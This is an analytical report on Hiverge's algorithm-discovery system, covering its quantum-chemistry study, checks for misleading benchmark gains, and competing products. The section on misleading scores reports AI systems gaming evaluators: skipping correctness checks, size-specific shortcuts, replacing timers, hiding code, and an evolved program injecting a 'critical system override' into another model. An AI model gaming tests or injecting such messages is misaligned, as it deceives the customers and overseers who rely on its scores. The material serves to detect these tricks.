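The Hive found programs that calculate the energies of three small molecules on a quantum computer, using far fewer circuit evaluations than two established methods. This is the best documented use of the Hive. Quantinuum, one of Hiverge's two named customers, published a first account in December 2025, *Automated Quantum Algorithm Discovery for Quantum Chemistry*, by Brunner, Clark and colleagues. The full study, by Finger and colleagues, followed in March 2026.

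Hiverge and its customer Quantinuum wrote both accounts together, and some of their people had collaborated before. Konstantinos Meichanetzidis, who endorsed the Hive on Quantinuum's behalf, had written a paper with Alhussein Fawzi and Romera-Paredes on simplifying quantum circuits with AlphaTensor. Still, the study names its baselines and analyzes the components of the evolved algorithms, so readers can judge much of it for themselves.

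### The task

A molecule's ground state is the arrangement of its electrons with the lowest energy. Chemists use that energy to predict how strongly atoms bind and how fast they react. The usual accuracy target, called chemical precision, is to come within 1.6 millihartree (thousandths of a hartree, a unit of energy) of the exact value. At room temperature, an error of that size in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate about fivefold.

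Each qubit in a quantum computer can record whether one of the places available to an electron is full or empty. In the simple description that the study used, lithium hydride (LiH) needs 12 qubits, water (H₂O) 14 and fluorine (F₂) 20. A quantum state can combine every pattern of full and empty places, and the number of patterns doubles with each extra qubit, from 4,096 for 12 qubits to about a million for 20. As more qubits are added, an ordinary computer eventually runs out of memory.

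### How a variational algorithm works

A variational quantum algorithm starts from an approximate state that an ordinary computer can compute easily. It then applies a sequence of operators, each of which moves one or two electrons to different places, to a degree set by an adjustable angle *θ*. The quantum computer measures the energy of the result, an ordinary computer changes the angles, and the two repeat this until the energy stops falling.

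No state can have less energy than the ground state, so

*E*(*θ*) ≥ *E*₀

where *E*(*θ*) is the energy of the state that the circuit prepares and *E*₀ is the energy of the ground state. Apart from measurement noise, a lower energy is therefore always a better answer, which makes it a convenient score for an evolutionary search.

Suppose a molecule has only two patterns. The starting one has an energy of −1 hartree, the other has an energy of 0, and a coupling of −0.1 hartree allows them to mix. An operator that rotates the first pattern towards the second by an angle *θ* gives

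*E*(*θ*) = −cos²*θ* − 0.2 sin *θ* cos *θ*

The energy is −1.0000 at *θ* = 0, −1.0099 at 0.1 and −0.9995 at 0.2, so the best angle is close to 0.1. A circuit without this operator would have an error of 9.9 millihartree, six times the target.

A real molecule has many possible operators, and a circuit that used them all would be too long. Two-qubit gates, which link one qubit to another, are the main source of noise. On Quantinuum's H2 computer, each gate has an error rate of about 0.1%, so a circuit with 300 of them has about a 27% chance of at least one error. The algorithm also has to limit the number of circuit evaluations. Each evaluation measures the energy for one set of angles, which takes thousands of runs on real hardware.

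ADAPT-VQE, a variational quantum eigensolver (VQE) method from 2019, builds a short circuit by adding one operator at a time. It calculates how steeply each operator in a pool would lower the energy if its angle moved slightly away from zero. It adds the steepest one, retunes every angle in the circuit, and repeats.

QEB-ADAPT-VQE, from 2021, tests several operators before choosing one. The version that Finger and colleagues used tunes the whole circuit with each of the ten steepest operators in turn and keeps the one that lowers the energy most. This can produce a shorter circuit, but it takes many more evaluations.

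### What the Hive changed

The Hive evolved a function called `generate_ansatz()`, which takes a description of a molecule and returns a complete circuit. ("Ansatz" is physicists' word for a trial solution.) Quantinuum's chemistry software provided the molecular data, and a library from Nvidia, which later invested in Hiverge, simulated the circuits on graphics processors. Programs scored higher for accuracy until they reached chemical precision, and after that they also scored higher for using fewer circuit evaluations and two-qubit gates.

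The search produced a separate algorithm for each molecule. It used only a few bond lengths (distances between atoms), and the researchers then tested each algorithm on other bond lengths of the same molecule. Long bonds are generally harder because the easily obtained starting state becomes a poor approximation.

| | LiH | H₂O | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Circuit evaluations per bond length | A few hundred | 1,000 to 10,000 | A few hundred |
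| Saving in evaluations | Orders of magnitude against both methods | About 10 times against ADAPT-VQE, 100 times against QEB-ADAPT-VQE | Large against both methods |
| Operators in the circuit | Fewer than ten | Tens | Similar to both methods, but often only a handful at long bond lengths |
| Two-qubit gates | Similar to the other methods or fewer | A few hundred | Often only tens at long bond lengths |

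For LiH and F₂, the older methods also traced the energy curve well, so the Hive's advantage was mainly that its algorithm needed less computation. For water, the older methods often stalled at long bond lengths with errors of roughly 1 to 10 millihartree, while the Hive's algorithm kept its error within the target. Some of this difference may arise because both older methods stop when adding another operator would lower the energy too little. A lower stopping threshold might have improved their results, but it would have required even more evaluations.

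The saving in gates is less consistent than the saving in evaluations. Much of the saving in evaluations arises because both older methods tune their angles using gradients, which show how the energy responds to a small change in each angle. In this study, a gradient took four evaluations per angle, so a circuit with eight angles needs 32 evaluations for each gradient, or 640 if tuning takes 20 steps. QEB-ADAPT-VQE has to tune ten versions of the circuit before it can add an operator.

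The researchers had asked the Hive to avoid gradients, and that instruction probably accounts for much of the saving. By 2025, other researchers had already published adaptive methods without gradients, including one that needs only five circuit measurements for each operator it adds. Finger and colleagues cite several such methods but compare the Hive only with two well-known baselines, ADAPT-VQE and QEB-ADAPT-VQE. The Hive's gain over those two is large, but its gain over the best method available in 2026 could be much smaller.

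### Which parts of the LiH algorithm mattered

To find out where the gains came from, Finger and colleagues stripped the LiH algorithm down to a basic version and added its main parts back one at a time. They tested each version at bond lengths of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

| Level | What it adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic | Tries operators in a fixed order and tunes only the newest angle | Misses the target at all three lengths |
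| 1. Scoring | Tries the most promising operators first | Reaches the target at 1.5 and 2.0 Å |
| 2. Growth control | Accepts smaller improvements as the circuit grows, and postpones near-duplicates | Slightly better precision, sometimes with more evaluations and gates |
| 3. Optimisation | Starts each new angle at an estimate and tunes it with a fixed number of evaluations | Largest cut in evaluations |
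| 4. Refinement | Tunes all the angles again at the end | Reaches the target at 2.5 Å, but uses more evaluations |
| 5. Compression | Rounds the angles to a few set values and removes those near zero | Largest cut in two-qubit gates |

The scoring at level 1 relies on MP2, an approximation that Christian Møller and Milton Plesset published in 1934. An ordinary computer can calculate it without running any circuits. In the two-pattern example, the same kind of approximation gives

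best angle ≈ coupling / gap

energy saved ≈ coupling² / gap

where the gap is the difference in energy between the patterns, and the coupling is taken without its sign. With a coupling of 0.1 and a gap of 1, the formulas predict an angle of 0.1 and a saving of 0.0100 hartree. The true values are 0.0987 and 0.0099. The algorithm can therefore rank the operators before it tests any of them, and it already has a good first guess for each angle.

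The approximation gets worse as a bond stretches because the gap shrinks. If the gap in the example falls to 0.1, the formulas give an angle of 1 and a saving of 0.1 hartree, but the true values are 0.55 and 0.062. This is consistent with scoring alone failing at 2.5 Å.

The fixed number of evaluations at level 3 works because the energy follows a simple wave when only one angle changes. In the two-pattern example, three evaluations determine the whole wave, including its lowest point. The wave is slightly more complicated in a larger circuit, but a few evaluations are still enough. Two published methods, Rotosolve and ExcitationSolve, use the same property, and Finger and colleagues describe the Hive's approach as closely related to them.

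Tuning one angle at a time can leave earlier angles off their best values, because adding a new operator can change those values, especially when the bond is long. Level 4 corrects this by retuning all the angles once the list of operators is final.

The algorithms for the other molecules have similar parts, but the parts contribute different amounts. For water, scoring the operators by itself had almost no effect. Careful tuning of each new angle brought the first big improvement, and the algorithm needed all five additions to reach the target at the longest of the three bond lengths tested. For fluorine, the crucial addition at long bond lengths was a repair step. When the search stalls, this step tunes recent angles again and, if that fails, the rest of the circuit too.

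These tests give a good picture of how the algorithms work, but they don't measure the exact value of each part. The researchers divided up the code by hand, with help from a language model, and added the parts in only one order. A part that seems unimportant at level 2 might matter more after level 4 is added. The basic version also kept some of the evolved program's time-saving features, such as its store of already calculated energies, so it was not the program the search started from.

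### How much did the Hive discover?

Brunner and colleagues wrote that the Hive worked from "an extremely basic starting point" and "remarkably" converged on a structure resembling ADAPT-VQE. The starting code was basic, but by their account it already had one function for choosing the next operator and another for updating the angles, which together give ADAPT-VQE most of its structure. The language models had also very likely seen papers on ADAPT-VQE in training.

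The prompt was also far from basic. The published example, for water, even put a figure on one of its eight suggested techniques: a saving of about 80% in calls to the quantum computer or simulator. This table compares the suggestions with what the final algorithms do:

| What the evolved algorithms do | Closest suggestion in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Rank operators with MP2 | Score operators cheaply before testing them, for example by how full the orbitals are |
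| Prefer operators that act over short distances | Penalise operators that link distant qubits |
| Tune only the newest angle as the circuit grows | The same |
| Tune all the angles again later | The same, every few steps or when progress stalls |
| Test several promising operators before growing the circuit (F₂) | Test the top five briefly |
| Exclude operators that break the molecule's symmetry (F₂) | The same |
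| Relax the acceptance rule as the circuit grows (LiH) | None |
| Round the angles (LiH) and remove negligible operators | None, although the score rewarded circuits with fewer gates |

The prompts for LiH and fluorine may have differed, so the match is only approximate. Even so, people suggested several of the ideas behind the largest gains, including scoring the operators and tuning one angle at a time.

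The use of MP2 is the best candidate for an idea the search contributed. David Zsolt Manrique, a quantum chemist at Quantinuum and an author of both accounts, found it "amazing that the Hive converged to a domain-expert level idea". He was also impressed by how systematically the search fine-tuned the MP2 rules over many rounds, which he thought an expert would find difficult to do by hand. But MP2 is standard chemistry, and earlier researchers had used it to rank operators in quantum algorithms. Finger and colleagues also cite precedents for rounding or removing small angles.

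The Hive therefore seems to have found effective combinations of known techniques, with carefully tuned settings, rather than a new principle. This is still useful, because a chemist could have assembled a similar algorithm only by choosing dozens of thresholds and testing how they interacted.

The paper doesn't report a search without the eight suggestions, which would show how much they mattered. The team published the skeleton, so outsiders could run such a search with another system. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery* describes a suitable tool, which combines an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with the same Nvidia simulation software.

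### The run on a quantum computer

Almost all of these results come from noiseless simulations. In early 2026, the team ran one of the LiH circuits, for a bond length of 2.0 Å, on Quantinuum's H2-1 computer. The algorithm had already chosen the operators and angles, so the team used the machine only to measure the energy. They ran each measurement circuit 10,000 times and discarded runs that broke a symmetry the molecule must obey, since noise must have corrupted them.

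The measured energy differed from the exact value by 3.1 millihartree, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.4 millihartree. That range includes the target of 1.6, so the result is consistent with chemical precision but doesn't show that the circuit achieved it. If the uncertainty is one standard deviation of a bell curve, and nothing else is known about the true error, there is only about a one in four chance that the true error is within 1.6 millihartree. Cutting the uncertainty to 0.8 millihartree would take about 18 times as many runs.

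More runs would not remove any steady error caused by noise in the machine. In simulations of H2-1's noise, with the same correction, the Hive's circuits had errors of about 6 to 12 millihartree across three bond lengths, compared with 13 to 15 for QEB-ADAPT-VQE's circuits and 100 or more for ADAPT-VQE's. The Hive's hardware result was better than its simulated ones, either by luck or because the simulation exaggerated the noise. The hardware run was also more demanding than most earlier ones for LiH, which had simplified the problem until it needed only a few qubits.

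Finger and colleagues then simulated a much more reliable machine, on which two-qubit gates failed once in 100,000 operations instead of once in 1,000. The Hive's circuits met the target at all three bond lengths, with errors of 0.3 to 1.2 millihartree. No Quantinuum computer is that reliable without error correction. According to an October 2026 article by Quantinuum, two-qubit gates on its newer Helios machine fail about 0.08% of the time, roughly 80 times the simulated rate.

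### Could it help with molecules that nobody has solved?

An ordinary computer can solve all three molecules exactly, but only using a deliberately crude description of each. The researchers judged the Hive's answers against these exact solutions. The crude description gives LiH an energy of −7.88 hartree at a bond length of 1.5 Å, while its true energy is about −8.07. The gap is more than 100 times the target, although part of such an error cancels out when chemists compare two energies. The study tests algorithms and adds nothing to what chemists know about LiH.

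A quantum computer could be useful for larger molecules, but Finger and colleagues do not expect ADAPT-VQE and its relatives to scale to them. One reason is barren plateaus, which *Greedy Gradient-free Adaptive Variational Quantum Algorithms* describes as regions where the gradients vanish. An optimiser there has no slope to follow. Avoiding gradients doesn't necessarily help, because if the energy hardly changes with the angles, any method needs a huge number of runs to detect the difference.

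The search also scales poorly because it tests each candidate by simulating circuits, and storing a general state of 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes of memory. Molecules small enough to simulate exactly don't require a quantum computer, so a useful algorithm would have to evolve on small molecules and then work on large ones.

Nobody has shown that the Hive's algorithms work on molecules other than the ones they were developed for. The held-out cases are good evidence that each algorithm works along the whole energy curve of its own molecule, but Brunner and colleagues left transfer to other molecules as an open question, and the March study did not settle it. The code gives some reason for doubt. The water algorithm has special rules for bond lengths between 1.9 and 2.2 Å, and the fluorine algorithm has a similar window from 1.95 to 2.15 Å, but a different molecule would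 probably be difficult at other lengths.

Transfer also determines whether the search is worthwhile. The comparison of circuit evaluations leaves out those used by the search itself. Suppose a search tests 10,000 programs on five bond lengths each, with 1,000 evaluations per test, for a total of 50 million. If the winning program saves 100,000 evaluations per bond length, it must run on 500 bond lengths to make up for the search. One small molecule would rarely need that many, but a program that worked on hundreds of molecules could easily reach that number. The comparison would be more favourable still if the search used cheap simulated evaluations and the savings came on expensive quantum hardware.

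Other teams are working on ways around the limit on simulation. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Heras, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical proof to check programs too large for today's classical or quantum computers to test. It reports roughly tenfold improvements in scientific applications. Proof suits programs that must follow an exact specification. It is harder to apply to a heuristic such as the Hive's, which works well on the molecules tested but is not guaranteed to work on others.

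The Hive could also search for better components for larger algorithms. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for circuits that perform common calculations, such as those used in chemistry and number theory. In seven of eight tasks, the search reduced both the number of qubits and the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive three-qubit operation. Finger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for error-corrected machines, where quantum phase estimation can find ground states efficiently if it starts from a good enough approximation. The Hive could search for circuits that prepare this approximation with fewer resources.

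### The follow-up on optimisation

On 16 March 2026, Quantinuum announced a second project with Hiverge, this time also involving Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. It concerns combinatorial optimisation, or choosing the best of a very large number of combinations. Quantinuum's examples include placing storage in a power grid, arranging fuel in a nuclear reactor and designing molecules.

In the storage problem, each qubit could represent one possible site, with 1 for building there and 0 for not building. A quantum optimisation algorithm is designed to prepare a state in which measuring the qubits is likely to give a good combination of sites. The Hive evolved such algorithms on simulated quantum computers, using Nvidia processors rented from Amazon. The researchers then tested the fittest algorithm on other instances of the problem.

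Quantinuum's announcement gives no results, baseline or problem sizes for those tests, and no paper with figures seems to have followed. The announcement mentions quantum hardware only as somewhere a promising algorithm could run later. The project shows that Quantinuum wanted to continue working with Hiverge, but it adds nothing measurable to the chemistry results.

There is reasonable evidence that AI can improve quantum algorithms. In *Beyond QAOA*, a review of AI and quantum computing for combinatorial optimisation, Lau (2026) concludes that machine learning already reduces the number of quantum evaluations and finds better starting settings. But a better quantum algorithm may still be worse than one that runs on an ordinary computer. For example, 20 possible storage sites give only about a million combinations, and a laptop can check them all.

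A useful test would therefore compare the Hive's quantum algorithm with the best conventional solver on the same problems, and count the full time and cost of each. Quantinuum proposed much the same standard in its October article and acknowledged that no quantum computer without error correction had yet shown a broadly accepted, repeatable and scalable advantage on a real industrial workload.

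## How can a buyer tell a real gain from a misleading score?

A buyer should measure the winning program again on cases the search never used, check its answers with separate code, and run it beside the old system before relying on it. These checks are needed even though Dina described the Hive's gains as directly measurable. A measured gain can be false even when everyone involved is honest, because of a lucky measurement, overfitting to the sample cases, a loophole in the evaluator, or a score that leaves out something the customer needs.

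### Lucky measurements

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, and each one truly takes 100 milliseconds, the same as the customer's current program. The evaluator times each candidate once. The readings vary with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond because the computer is also doing other work. On average, the lowest of 1,000 readings is 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, or about 96.8 milliseconds, so the search reports a gain of 3.2%. When the customer times the winner again, it takes about 100 milliseconds, because the search picked it for a reading that was low by chance.

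A longer search increases the false gain. With 100,000 candidates, the fastest reading would be about 95.6. Averaging 100 timings of every candidate would reduce the false gain among 1,000 candidates to 0.3%, but that takes 100,000 timings. Timing every candidate once, then timing only the winner another 100 times and discarding its first reading, takes 1,100.

Usually some candidates really are faster. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard statistical model to this situation. If the candidates' true times have a standard deviation of *s* and the measurement errors one of *e*, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is on average

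*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the share is 20%. If the candidates are on average as fast as the old program, the best of 1,000 would appear 3.6% faster but actually be about 0.7% faster.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from a search for reward formulas used in training AI agents. The best candidate from an evolutionary method scored 0.707 in the search, which tested each candidate with three random seeds per task. When the researchers retested three finalists from this method with ten new seeds per task, all three scored lower, and the best got 0.596. But all three finalists from a random search scored higher when retested, which lucky selection can't explain. The new seeds may have suited them better. A customer should therefore retest the old program alongside the new one, under the same conditions.

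### Overfitting to the sample cases

A program can also score well on the sample cases every time and do worse on others. Timing it again on the same cases won't reveal this, because the original measurement was accurate.

Hu and Tang measured how large this effect can be. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on held-out items, so a score of 80% would mean a true accuracy of 60% to 67%. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

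Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably improve the final results. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A customer who measured a gain of 5 points on 64 held-out cases could not tell whether it was real. The held-out cases also no longer provide an independent test if the customer tries 20 programs on them and buys the best.

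*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve found more general programs when researchers showed it earlier solutions only for small versions of a problem. It also did better when they scored each program on a family of related problems. A delivery company could similarly score its planner on several cities instead of one.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

In that paper, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner describe what they call a "cheating phenomenon", which they observed when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem was Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team looked for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

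Computers usually store such distances to limited precision, so the evaluator at first accepted distances that matched to many decimal places. Tao (2025) wrote in a blog post about the paper that AlphaEvolve then put many of the points in almost the same place, so that the evaluator couldn't distinguish their distances.

The team then scaled each polygon to a width of 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If two neighbouring vertices are a millionth apart, this multiplies the error by a trillion. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at an equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

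Another problem asks for the largest sofa that can go round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve specified the sofa's position only at particular moments, so the sofa could have passed through a wall between those moments. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, and AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the optimal shape. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours, although Tao said that designing an evaluator without loopholes took a good deal of human effort. A company's rules are often messier than a geometry problem, so its evaluator may take longer to design.

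In the best-known commercial case, from February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese startup that Nvidia also backs, said its AI CUDA Engineer could produce code for Nvidia chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same work in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Users soon found that the claim was wrong, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). A flaw in the evaluation code had let some programs avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, called some of the programs "bogus". Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised to revise its paper, according to a statement added to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

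Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a program can pass a test without doing any work. The evaluator first runs a trusted program, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. The new program then does nothing, and the evaluator reads the old answer from the same part of memory as if it were the new program's output.

Outsiders caught Sakana's error because they could examine its kernels. A customer with a private evaluator has no outsiders to check its results, and misleading scores are still common. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* covers GSO, a benchmark in which AI models speed up real codebases, as a Hiverge customer might want. A model gamed the benchmark in up to 30% of its attempts, in ways that the correctness tests missed. Claude Fable 5 similarly gamed the CIFAR-10 speedrun.

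### Costs that the score leaves out

A score can be accurate and still omit something important. If a delivery company scores routes only by kilometres driven, the search may find a method that saves fuel by always leaving the same customer until late in the evening.

A search can raise a score while worsening something the customer forgot to measure. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, scores kernels for correctness and speed. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also measured memory, and found that 28% of the correct kernels by GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch versions. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash on a large job. Memory is easy to add to the score once somebody has noticed the problem.

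### What the checks catch

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated timing | Lucky readings | Tricks that fool the timer every time |
| Held-out cases | Overfitting | Loopholes that work on any case |
| Independent validity check | Wrong answers | Correct answers that took longer than the timer recorded |
| Formal proof | Any breach of the written specification | Anything missing from the specification |
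| Reading the code | Tricks that pass every test | Subtle faults in long programs |
| Trial run beside the old system | Costs left out of the score, and recent changes in the business | Rare events that don't occur during the trial |

**Repeated timing** is the easiest check. Fulcrum, an outside party, timed Hiverge's CIFAR-10 program, and its result almost exactly matched the claimed record.

The old program has to run at its best settings too. PyTorch has a one-line setting, TF32, that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent Nvidia chips with little loss of accuracy. The original KernelBench left it off. On problems that combine several operations, turning it on cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. Stricter correctness tests then lowered the figure only to 0.85, so the unfair baseline inflated this result more than gaming did.

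The models in that study wrote kernels without feedback, so its results are weak evidence of how well a long search like the Hive's would do. Real gains were possible even against a well-tuned baseline. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch was already using the fast hardware, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the same kind of problem.

**An independent validity check** should use inputs that the search has not seen and that differ from the samples. KernelBench drew its test numbers from between 0 and 1. One of its tasks was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct if no number is negative, and it appeared 374 times faster than PyTorch's version. Zhang and colleagues caught this by reversing the signs of the inputs. Changing only the size of the input array would not have worked, because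 the kernel used its shortcut only at the exact size in the test and computed ReLU correctly at any other. They also multiplied the inputs by 3 and by 0.01 to expose other faults.

The program being tested must not be able to alter the test. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Nvidia chips, lists programs that replaced the timing function, or saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others moved their work to a second queue that the timer did not measure. That work finishes before the answer is checked, so the answer is correct and only the timing is false. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

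*SOL-ExecBench* uses two other defences that a customer could copy. Its developers set an AI agent loose on every problem before release, and removed the problems where it found loopholes. They also calculate the shortest time that the hardware allows:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Suppose a program must read 1 gigabyte and write 1 gigabyte, on a chip that can move 4,000 gigabytes per second. It needs at least half a millisecond. If the evaluator reports a hundredth of a millisecond, either the program has skipped some of the work or somebody has miscalculated the limit. Comparing the reported time with the limit can't detect a false gain of 5% in a program that is much slower than the limit.

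Formal proof could show that a delivery planner never omits a customer or overloads a van, but not that next month's routes will be shorter, because that depends on the orders.

Proof also takes more work than testing. In the 2025 AlphaEvolve experiments, Google's AlphaProof produced a computer-checked proof for one family of constructions, but the researchers had to check harder cases by hand. Proof tools have since become more useful, and Google DeepMind's agents proved their improved quantum algorithms correct in 2026, but people must still decide what to prove. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study using AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

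**A trial run** tests the program in the complete system. The safest version gives the old and new route planners the same orders every day but uses only the old planner's routes. Suppose the daily difference in cost between the two has a standard deviation of 5%. After 100 days, the standard error of the average saving would be 0.5 percentage points. If the company used the planners on different days, and daily costs had a standard deviation of 20%, it would need 3,200 days with each planner to get the same precision.

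The comparison still relies on calculated costs, so the company should then try the new routes on a few vans to find out whether drivers can follow them. But a trial can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs on one day in 1,000, a 100-day trial has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Does readable code make an algorithm safe to deploy?

In the Mindstone talk, Alhussein Fawzi called neural networks a black box that is "not safe to deploy" and contrasted them with the Hive's code, which engineers can read. *KernelBench-Verified* offers some evidence that reading code helps. After all its tests, 453 kernels still appeared faster than PyTorch, so Zhang and colleagues had two language models read each one. Both models flagged the same six. People reviewed those and found that two were legitimate and four were gaming the test in ways that rerunning the existing tests would not have revealed.

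But kernels are usually short, and the Hive's planner for Airbus was 1,600 lines long. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations, so an engineer can understand every line and still not know how the whole program will behave. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that when AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution, the researchers could not easily interpret the programs, although they could still study the solutions. The Airbus planner ended up as a program of this kind.

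Code can also mislead the people who read it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs with an impressive new section that either never runs or produces a result the rest of the program ignores. Automatic analysis can find sections that never run. *SOL-ExecBench* reports submissions that hid ready-made machine code inside a string of text, where a reviewer could not read it.

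A language model can read long programs quickly, but it may be open to manipulation. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the evolved program had to solve logic puzzles by questioning a weaker language model. As a reader of Tao's post pointed out, the program got a perfect score by sending that model a "critical system override" that required truthful answers. A candidate program could include a similar message in its code comments to influence an AI reviewer.

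For many planning problems, checking each plan is safer than trying to understand the planner. A few dozen lines of code can confirm that every customer is on a route and no van is overloaded. If the new planner's plan fails this check, the company uses the old planner that day. If there is time to run both planners every day, the company can use the cheaper valid plan, so a poor plan from the new planner does no harm.

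This protection would work equally well for a neural network, so Fawzi's argument overstates how much safer readable code is. Readability is more useful after something goes wrong, because an engineer can trace a bad plan to a particular rule and change it. A customer who receives a 1,600-line planner should also have a short, separate checker, and its engineers should read every line of the checker.

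## Can general models or richer rivals do the same work?

A company with a sound evaluator could use it with a coding agent, Google's AlphaEvolve or free software instead of going to Hiverge. Discovery Loop, a new company run by one of Hiverge's seed investors, may become another option. It announced its funding round, 30 times the size of Hiverge's, one day before Hiverge did.

### General models that find algorithms

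The first argument that Hiverge will be overtaken is that general models have become better at finding algorithms. In autumn 2025, Alhussein Fawzi could reasonably say that coding agents were not good at finding fundamental ones. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous problem, with no human input, according to Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's AI reached the same result that month.

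A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. People had found faster methods, but each one's worst-case time still grew like 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c*. According to a well-known conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, no method could avoid this. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the conjecture is false.

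This is a much deeper discovery than anything Hiverge has published, but it may not make any company's software faster. As an invented example, suppose that for a problem with *n* variables, an old algorithm takes 2^(0.4*n*) steps and a new one takes 2^(10*n*^0.9). With 100 variables, the old algorithm takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, and the new one takes 2⁶³¹. The new one is faster only when *n* is more than 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, and neither could ever finish a problem that large.

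Companies also rarely face the worst case, and existing solvers can already handle some very large practical problems. A Hiverge customer wants a program that runs faster on its own data and machines, which a theorem about worst cases doesn't provide.

The result still weakens the argument that discovering algorithms requires a specialist's product. Claude Fable 5 also beat Hiverge's own CIFAR-10 record, which is more direct evidence on practical speed.

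### What Google and open-source projects offer

AlphaEvolve is the closest commercial substitute for the Hive. Google announced a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to every Google Cloud customer on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

Google supplies the language models, the store of candidate programs and the component that writes the prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator, as with the Hive. In a Google tutorial, the candidates run on the customer's computer and only the service that writes them runs in the cloud. A company could therefore keep its order data in-house, although it would still have to send its code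 to Google's models.

Some of AlphaEvolve's customers want the kind of work that Hiverge sells. FM Logistic reported a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In a statement that Google Cloud published, the retailer Coolblue said it used about 200 iterations to improve its sales forecasts by more than 5%. These are customers' statements in a supplier's publicity, so they deserve about as much trust as Hiverge's account of its satellite work for Airbus, although they include percentages, which the Airbus account lacks.

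A company can also use free software and pay only for the models and the computing. OpenEvolve is a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, and researchers at Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which aims to need fewer samples. A short search can be very cheap, though the engineers' time would cost far more. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the list price of 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about four dollars.

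### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined it. Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, mentions an August report of talks at around $10 billion.

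| | Hiverge | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round | $40 million | $1.2 billion |
| Staff | 11 on the jobs site Built In | 43 |
| Latest round per employee | $3.6 million | $28 million |
| First market | Companies that need better algorithms | Its own machine learning research |
| Later aims | More customers and a larger platform | Science and engineering, including medicines and solar energy |
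| Results so far | Speedrun records, a chemistry paper and the Airbus contest | Early results shared privately with a few companies |

Discovery Loop's agents propose an experiment, run it, learn from the result and repeat. Dean reports more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", but that figure counts attempts and doesn't measure how much improvement any of them produced. He also estimates that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. Hiverge has much more public evidence for its technology.

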